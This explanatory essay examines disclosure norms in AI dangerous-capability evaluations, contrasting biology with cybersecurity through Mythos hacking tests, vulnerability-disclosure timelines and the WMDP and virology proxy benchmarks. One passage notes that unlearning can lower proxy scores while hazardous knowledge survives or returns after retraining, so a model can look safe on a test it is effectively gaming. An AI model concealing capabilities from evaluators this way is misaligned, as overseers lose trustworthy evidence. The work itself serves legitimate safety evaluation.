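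A second experiment could test whether more detail about past attacks leads to better safeguards. Small teams would each build a filter to stop a chatbot revealing the ending of a detective novel. One group of teams would learn only how often earlier filters had failed, a second would also learn which kinds of attack had worked, and a third would get the attacks themselves. Fresh testers would then attack every filter with new methods. If the share of attacks that got through varied between teams with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 16 teams in each group would be enough to detect a five-point improvement.

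Neither experiment would show how officials use a report. Governments could ask the staff who draft a biosecurity measure to note which documents they used, whether those were public, and what they wanted to know but couldn't find. Evaluators could then compare the unanswered questions with the details they had withheld.

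## Why biology and cybersecurity follow different disclosure norms

Evaluators usually publish more about hacking tests than about biological ones. Cybench, a hacking benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2024, has 40 tasks from past competitions, and anyone can download them. Anthropic published none of the 33 questions in the biological weapons test mentioned earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute describes its hacking tests in some detail. In April 2026 it tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company's network. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking it over completely, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute also published the computing budget,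 a chart of each model's progress past the attack's main milestones, and a separate paper describing the network. It even reported that in a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, Mythos got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary computers. A biological evaluator would probably withhold that detail, because it hints at what is holding the model back.

In May, the AI Security Institute's follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and the second simulation in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement on the 32-step attack could easily be chance, but no model had finished the second simulation before.

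The fields differ partly because of what evaluators test. The simulated network belongs to no real company, so publishing a full account of how to attack it endangers nobody directly. Biological evaluators also publish more when they use harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did in giving results for 22 laboratory steps. The fields also treat real discoveries differently. Security researchers expect anyone who finds a flaw in a popular program to publish it eventually, but few biologists would expect the same of someone who finds a way to make a virus deadlier.

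### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain much of this difference with a framework that compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. OpenAI had delayed releasing GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it, and critics used arguments from computer security to call for prompt publication. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics had applied a rule from that field without checking whether the conditions behind it held for AI. Their framework leaves out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so research that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

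Disclosure norms depend largely on whether a defence exists. Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a patch within weeks, and they need a description of the flaw to write one. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Knowing how to make a weapon may not help with defence at all. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker.

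A defence also has to reach the people who need it. A company can fix its website once and protect every visitor, and many programs update themselves over the internet. A vaccine has to reach people one at a time, and some will refuse it.

Publishing information does less harm if attackers would have found it anyway. Software flaws are plentiful and usually easier to find than a scientific discovery, so attackers may well find one before the software's maker fixes it. A biological insight that took a specialist team years to reach is more likely to be new to an attacker.

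Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine might, all ten will publish, even if each would have preferred that none did. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. An evaluator who followed this advice could not justify publishing a risky elicitation method by pointing out that a rival was about to publish a similar one.

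Finally, a publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In cybersecurity, ready-made attack code widens this zone to include beginners. The zone is narrower in biology because a reader also needs laboratory skill and materials. This is a reason to publish biological findings more freely, so the case for secrecy in biology rests mainly on the lack of a defence and the difficulty of discovery.

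In the framework, the more harm a pathogen could do, the larger the effect of publishing research on it, whether that effect is good or bad. Deadliness alone therefore doesn't determine whether to publish. If a finding about a very deadly virus led quickly to a good treatment, the deadliness would be a reason to publish the finding.

### How a software flaw becomes public

Security researchers call their usual procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It has four steps:

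1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read, this means the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers.
2. The finder sets a deadline, by long convention about 90 days.
3. The maker writes a patch and releases it.
4. The finder waits while users install the patch, often for 30 or 45 days, and then publishes the technical details. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder usually publishes anyway.

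The deadline keeps the maker from putting off the work indefinitely. The wait after the patch exists because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw.

People who find software flaws make exceptions to their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a software maker ask for 14 more days if it is making progress on a fix. The deadline falls to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps the information from defenders.

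Biology has no equivalent for most of these steps. No company is responsible for the human immune system, so a researcher who finds a weakness in it has no company to report it to. A defence also takes far longer to develop. In 2020, with exceptional funding and urgency, the first widely tested covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. If a researcher had found such a virus and published after 90 days, the vaccine would still have been about eight months away, and most of the world's population would have waited even longer for it. The threat of publication could not have sped up the trials much.

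### Legal limits and professional habits

The law lets cybersecurity evaluators test the dangerous act more directly than biology evaluators can. Breaking into someone else's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, but evaluators can legally attack a network they built themselves. Anthropic looks for flaws in open-source programs, and in closed-source ones where it has authorisation.

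Evaluators can't legally have novices make a biological or chemical weapon to see whether a model helps. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or producing biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons and allows only small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, for purposes such as medicine and protection. Many countries also require a licence to handle dangerous pathogens.

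These limits make biological results harder to interpret. A hacking test shows whether a model can take over a simulated network, but a score on stand-in biology tasks means little without an explanation of how the tasks relate to a real project, and evaluators are most reluctant to publish that explanation. Hacking tests have gaps too. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

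Disclosure norms also depend on a profession's history. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the Manhattan Project was more secretive than locksmiths and influenza researchers, who are often more secretive than people who look for software flaws. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the habits of a field in which repairs are cheap, but building owners would have had to change their locks by hand.

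Hacking evaluations may involve a milder version of this mistake. No single company can patch away a model's ability to take over a weakly defended network. After testing Mythos, UK AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep logs. Each organisation has to do this itself, so the defence exists but spreads slowly. The usual argument for publishing software flaws therefore doesn't justify publishing the score, but publishing it is still reasonable because it gives attackers little help and may prompt some organisations to act.

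### Slow patches and quick biological fixes

Some software is nearly as hard to protect as people are. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Factories and hospitals may run equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. If a hospital can't update its scanners and replaces a tenth of them each year, a flaw that affects all of them when it is published will still affect 90% a year later.

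Even strict publishers of security flaws sometimes adjust their disclosure deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Anthropic agrees separate timetables for critical infrastructure. A hospital that can't patch a flaw in a scanner can still benefit from learning of it, since it could disconnect the scanner from the network. To do that, it needs to know which machine is affected and how attackers could reach it, but it doesn't need working attack code.

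Defenders can act quickly on some biological findings, however. If evaluators discover that a model can disguise a dangerous DNA sequence so that DNA sellers' screening software misses it, they could tell the sellers privately. They could then publish after the sellers have had time to update the software, much as they would with a browser flaw.

DNA screening is only partly comparable to software patching, because an attacker needs just one careless seller. A company that patches its browsers is safer even if others don't, but if 19 of 20 DNA sellers update their screening, an attacker can still order from the twentieth, and everyone remains at risk. Esvelt's purchase of DNA in 2023 showed that such gaps existed. A fixed disclosure deadline would therefore be riskier for DNA screening than for software, unless the person who found the flaw could confirm that nearly every seller had fixed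 it.

### What Anthropic withheld about Mythos

The Mythos announcement, discussed earlier as a possible attention hazard, also strained the usual procedure for disclosing software flaws. On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched and that they would withhold the details. Software makers had not yet heard about most of these flaws, because Anthropic had people check the most serious ones before reporting them. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how slowly the makers work.

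Carlini and colleagues were much more open about their methods. They explained that they put each program in a sealed container, gave Mythos a short prompt to find a security flaw, and had separate copies of the model examine different files, starting with the most promising. They also reported that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum would keep most information of this kind within trusted networks. Anthropic was protecting details of the individual flaws, but skilled readers could try the same method with another model.

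Anthropic published hashes of several withheld documents so that outsiders could check its claims later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can practically reconstruct a long, unpredictable document from its hash, but anyone who later gets the document can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which covers the 90-day deadline and another 45 days for users to install a patch.

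Biological evaluators could use hashes too. An evaluator could publish the hash of a dangerous transcript, and a government institute could later use it to confirm that it had received the same transcript. The hidden text would have to be hard to guess. If it were only the name of a virus, a reader could hash every known virus name and look for a match. A hash also shows only that nobody has altered a document, not that the document is accurate.

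### What Anthropic later released

Anthropic set up a public dashboard to track the flaws. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and the November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
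| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. The November figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be mistaken. Anthropic also had a backlog of confirmed flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report. Much of the secrecy therefore lasted because people could not check, report and fix flaws as fast as the models found them.

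According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company reveals each software flaw in stages. It publishes only a hash and a date before telling the maintainers, adds the severity after reporting the flaw to them, and names the program and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. By November the dashboard listed more than 90 public entries from CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws.

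One flaw seems to have gone through the whole disclosure process. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* described a flaw in wolfSSL, a program that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. By then the maintainers had patched it, but Anthropic was still withholding the technical details. The November dashboard lists a critical wolfSSL flaw that matches this description.

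Other releases came late. About three weeks after the dashboard opened, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found that it still showed only 27 patched flaws and that ten undisclosed ones had passed the 90-day deadline. He also thought the policy contradicted itself, because Anthropic promised in one place to release details as soon as a patch came out and in another to wait 45 days. The two promises are compatible if the first refers to a basic description and the second to full technical details, but Anthropic's newer policy keeps both without clarifying this.

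In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have protected users, but it also shows that a published timetable is only a rough guide to when the public will learn about a flaw.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 Google and Anthropic both decided to publish flaws sooner. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero would end its extra 30-day wait after a patch. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The 90-day period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

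Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, down from 45.

Both organisations argue that AI has made secrecy less useful, because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, and because attackers can use models to turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. Neither says how often flaws are rediscovered, but Garrity mentions one in OpenSSL, another widely used security program, that the company AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. Rival models are also catching up quickly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had completed UK AISI's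 32-step attack in two of ten attempts by the end of April, and the institute's May report put the figure at three.

A shorter disclosure deadline helps only if enough makers meet it. Suppose a maker would normally take 90 days to fix a flaw, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding it in each month that it stays secret. If they can use it from the month after they find it, they can exploit it for an average of 0.56 months before it is fixed: 0.20 in the second month and 0.36 in the third. With a 30-day deadline, attackers have no time to exploit the flaw if the maker meets the deadline and users install the patch at once. If the maker still takes 90 days, attackers have two full months to exploit it.

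On these assumptions, the shorter deadline reduces the danger only if more than 72% of makers meet it. If attackers had only a 2% chance of finding the flaw each month, the threshold would be 97%. A higher chance of rediscovery therefore makes a short deadline much easier to justify. But the true threshold is probably higher than 72%, because Bilge and Dumitraș found that attacks become far more numerous after a flaw is public.

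Makers raised similar concerns with Project Zero. They warned that some companies might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet, or fix bugs reported by Google before more serious ones reported by others. Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually for this reason. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers are eventually "just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic says it will include suggested patches with its reports where possible, and will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

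The two organisations disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero uses one deadline for all flaws. That argument can be true and shorter deadlines for serious flaws can still make sense, since a maker with limited staff should fix the most damaging flaws first.

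### Have hacking reports become more like biological ones?

In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, withheld nearly all the flaws it had found, and for a few weeks required outside partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Critics said this left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May, Anthropic began allowing partners to share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026).

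The secrecy that remained in cybersecurity was mostly temporary and covered particular flaws. UK AISI published its scores for Mythos in the usual detail, and Anthropic described its search method from the start. By contrast, biology evaluators generally set no date for releasing withheld questions or a full threat model, and the Forum's suggested 12-month limit applies only to vulnerabilities. The restrictions on who can use the strongest hacking models are a more lasting change, but evaluators can still publish those models' results.

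AI could widen the difference between the two fields' disclosure norms. Suppose models give attackers an 80% chance of finding a certain piece of information within a year, even if nobody publishes it. If the information is a software flaw, defenders have good reason to hurry, because the maker can fix the flaw after a private warning and users can then install the patch. If it is a way to make a virus more dangerous and nobody can develop a defence in time, publishing it would mainly remove the 20% chance that attackers don't find it that year.

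## Can hazardous knowledge be measured with questions that are safe to publish?

Biology evaluators keep many of their questions private because an attacker might learn something from them. They could publish far more if harmless questions, which they call proxy questions, measured dangerous knowledge well. Anyone could then test a model or check a company's results without handling hazardous material.

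### A test for lock-picking

Suppose 20 of the 100 apprentices in a locksmiths' association can open a lock without a key. The association wants to find out which ones, but doesn't want to publish a guide for burglars. It could ask about the history of locks, how factories make them, or what to do when a pick keeps slipping. The results below are invented.

| Subject of the test | Lock-pickers who pass (of 20) | Others who pass (of 80) | Lock-pickers among those who pass | Lock-pickers among those who fail |
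|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of locks | 10 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| How factories make locks | 20 | 40 | 33% | 0% |
| What to do when a pick slips | 18 | 4 | 82% | 3% |

The history test is safe to publish but doesn't show who can pick locks. The slipping-pick test identifies the lock-pickers well, but a burglar who read the questions and answers would gain part of the skill. The manufacturing test falls in between. Nobody can pick a lock without knowing how its parts fit together, so the test rules out any apprentice who fails, but most of those who pass can't pick locks either. If all 100 apprentices studied lock-making, they would all pass and the test would no longer rule anyone out.

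A harmless question can occasionally measure hazardous knowledge very well. If every lock-picker in town had learned from one manual that also covered clock repair, questions about clocks would identify them without helping a burglar. The questions would stop working if someone taught clock repair separately or removed the clock chapter from the manual.

### How WMDP was built

The best-known set of proxy questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that companies kept their tests of hazardous abilities private, which made it hard for other researchers to study or reduce the risk. They spent more than $200,000 on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. They also wanted a way to test "unlearning", altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge.

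They built the set in five steps:

1. Specialists described how a model might help an attacker at each stage of a project. In a cyberattack, the stages run from gathering information about the target to keeping control of it after breaking in.
2. They wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. For lock-picking, a precursor would be how the pins in a lock work, a neighbour would be how to cut a spare key, and a component would be how to choose the right size of pick.
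3. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question.
4. Experts flagged sensitive questions, and the team dropped every question they flagged. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.
5. With help from outside lawyers, the team checked the set against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information.

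One version of Li and colleagues' paper *The WMDP Benchmark* gives the benchmark's size as 4,157 questions, but the version in a 2024 conference's proceedings gives 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, divides the smaller set into 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

### The evidence from 122 withheld questions

The checks removed 122 biology questions, about one in 13, for being too sensitive. Li and colleagues kept these private and tested two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on them. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public biology questions, and after unlearning its scores on the two sets fell by similar amounts. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

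This evidence is encouraging but thin. It covers two models and one subject, and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The same project also produced both question sets from the same ideas about how an attack might happen, so anything important missing from those ideas is probably missing from both sets.

Similar scores before unlearning mostly show that the public and private questions were about equally hard. Yi-34B did better than Zephyr-7B on the public biology questions (76.3% to 65.5%), but also on MMLU (72.9% to 58.5%), a general exam that includes law and American history. A history exam might therefore have predicted which model would do better on the private questions. To establish that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge in particular, researchers would have to show that it predicts the private scores better than a general exam does.

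### Scores since 2024

In 2024 GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on computer security, compared with 25% for random guessing. By June 2025 Ho and Berg considered the benchmark largely saturated, meaning the best models' scores were clustered near the top.

Chemistry scores are still well short of 100%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gave scores between 58.6% and 78.2%. The lowest is slightly below GPT-4's score from 2024, although models have improved enormously since then. Refusals, ambiguous questions or differences in how the questions were asked could explain this low score better than a lack of chemical knowledge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can also saturate below 100%. Small differences between scores then reveal little about which model is more capable.

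WMDP helps rule out danger only when a model lacks the related knowledge it tests, so it is no longer much use for the best models. Researchers still use it to test unlearning, often on small, old models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, used Zephyr-7B again.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to troubleshoot problems that come up in practice. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the results in 2025. The test has 322 questions, some with images, and 57 virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Ho and Berg thought it much more informative than WMDP, many of whose questions reminded them of a science quiz.

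The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. As mentioned earlier, o3 scored 44% and later models scored 55–61%. In November 2026, Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam, which anyone can download, scored 52% on a newer version of the test without images, tying for third among 13 models, while experts scored 21.1%.

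SecureBio has not openly released the full set of questions. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* calls expert troubleshooting "inherently dual-use", because the same advice can help someone studying a disease and someone trying to spread one. AI Frontiers adds that the need for practical skill has been a barrier to misuse, since people normally have to qualify for access to dangerous pathogens before they can learn to work with them. A question that describes a failed experiment and gives the remedy teaches a little of that skill.

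The questions' originality makes them a better test but also riskier to publish. The writers chose problems whose answers people can't find on the internet, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising a web page. As a result, the answer key contains information that isn't already public. Many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers, so publishing their answers revealed much less, but models had probably read the same papers in training, which would make the questions a weaker test.

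Keeping the questions private also helps to stop models from training on them, which would matter even for a test on gardening.

Secrecy makes the scores harder to compare, because outsiders can't rerun the test in a standard form. OpenAI used the single-answer version described earlier, and Meta used only the 101 questions without images. A score of 44% on 101 questions has a margin of error of about ten points. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites a study in which questions without images showed the same main trends, so leaving out the images may matter less than changing the number of correct answers.

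### Publishing questions without answers

Evaluators can also make a question safer to publish by leaving out its answer. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried this with 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They argue that a set without an answer key is less hazardous, even if it names dangerous bacteria. One version of the set replaces each name with a placeholder, which the evaluator fills in before running the test.

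Some evaluators wanted the option of naming real pathogens in their questions because a harmless stand-in can mislead. Researchers publish less about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common bacterium, but historians may have written a great deal about the pathogen's use as a weapon. A model might therefore be better or worse at questions about the pathogen than at questions about the bacterium, and evaluators can't tell which from its answers about the bacterium alone.

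Without an answer key, though, a computer can't easily grade the test. Ackerman and colleagues needed 15 specialists, who each rated roughly 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. Two groups could use the same prompts and get different scores because their specialists disagreed, so publishing the prompts alone doesn't let outsiders fully check a result. A skilled attacker could also learn from a well-chosen question what to study.

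### Harmless stand-ins for laboratory work

Written questions can't test whether someone has the manual skill for laboratory work. To test that, researchers use harmless stand-ins, which Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Legal limits on weapons research may apply even to publishing results, and much of the relevant data is classified, especially data on how governments use AI. As a result, researchers often can't check a stand-in against the dangerous task it replaces.

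Laboratory tasks involve the same trade-off as questions. Growing yeast is safe and easy to describe in full, but someone who can do it may be unable to do anything more difficult. A task that used the same techniques as weapons work would be a better test, but it would also teach an attacker more. The 2026 laboratory trial reduced this problem by using tasks unconnected to one another.

Ho and Berg note that a study using a stand-in task may overestimate the danger if the task is too simple, or if researchers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may underestimate the danger if participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

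Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar each stand-in is to the real task and checking whether results on some tasks predict results on others. Their example of a passing standard is that the predictions account for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on tasks left out of the original analysis. That is a low standard for a safety decision, because if scores typically differed from their average by 20 points, predictions that just met it would still typically be wrong by about 17.

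### Passing the test without having the ability

A model can pass a proxy test and still fail the real task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model which has memorised facts may score as well as one that understands them, but may not be able to combine those facts into a plan. If a project depends on 20 separate facts and a model has a 90% chance of knowing each one, it has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

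The opposite mistake, relying too much on a low score, matters more for safety. Li and colleagues considered a low score reassuring because a model that fails WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But many models can now search the web, so they may be able to look up facts they don't know.

### Removing the knowledge that the test measures

A developer might also remove the proxy knowledge and leave the dangerous knowledge in place. It could do this unintentionally by choosing whichever unlearning method gives the lowest WMDP score.

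The scores on the 122 private questions are evidence that this did not happen to Li and colleagues' two models. Their method cut Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to what guessing would get, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. The method had removed knowledge of ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind, so a fall in the private scores was to be expected.

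Researchers are trying to make unlearning more precise so that models keep harmless knowledge. If they succeed, a low WMDP score will be weaker evidence that a model has lost the more dangerous knowledge, because a precise method could remove little beyond what the public questions cover.

A model may also score low but still have the knowledge. *ICCU* describes a method that relies on refusal rules, which presumably leaves the knowledge in the model. Even Li and colleagues' method offered little protection for open-weight models. When they made another model unlearn computer security and then trained it further, its score recovered.

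### What the choice of topics gives away

A list of harmless questions can still show what its writers are worried about. This is an attention hazard, and checking the questions one at a time doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues acknowledged that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". Their paper gives the number of questions in each category, and a reader might take the largest categories to be the most promising. It also mentions a stage of an attack for which the team limited its questions because the material was hazardous.

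The team tried to limit the problem by consulting outside biosecurity experts and then choosing areas that it thought would add little risk if made public. It left some areas out entirely. This makes the list safer but the test less complete, since the most worrying topics are the most likely to be missing. SecureBio made a similar choice with BioTIER when it hid the subject of one group of prompts.

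Evaluators could disguise their priorities by adding decoy topics. They might publish questions on 20 topics, count only ten towards the score, and privately tell a government institute which ten. Readers would then learn less from the choice of topics, but outsiders couldn't calculate the real score, and letting them do so was one of the main reasons to publish the questions.

### How to validate a proxy

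The most useful study would repeat the test with the 122 questions on a larger scale. A government institute could write its own private questions, using different specialists and different assumptions about how an attack might happen. It would test many models on the public proxy, the private questions and a general exam, and publish only how well the proxy predicted the private scores. If the correlation between proxy and private scores were 0.5 after allowing for general ability, about 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The models would have to be reasonably independent, because 30 versions of the same model would provide little more evidence than one.

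The institute should include models that have gone through several kinds of unlearning. If a model's public score falls by 40 points and its private score by only 10, the proxy no longer works for that model. Developers would also have to repeat the comparison when they adopt a new training method, because the proxy may not work for models trained that way.

Even this would only compare one set of questions with another. Researchers could test whether proxy questions predict what people can do by using a harmless skill that they can measure directly, such as picking practice locks. They would score several models on questions about how locks are made, then give each model to a different group of beginners and count how many locks each group opens. If the scores predicted those counts poorly, evaluators would have little reason to trust proxies for biology, where nobody can run the equivalent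 test.

Researchers could use a puzzle box to test whether a list of exam topics reveals useful information. Half of the participants would see only the list of topics from an exam on how to open the box, and the other half would see nothing. If the list cut the average time to open the box from 60 minutes to 40, evaluators should review their lists of topics as carefully as their questions.
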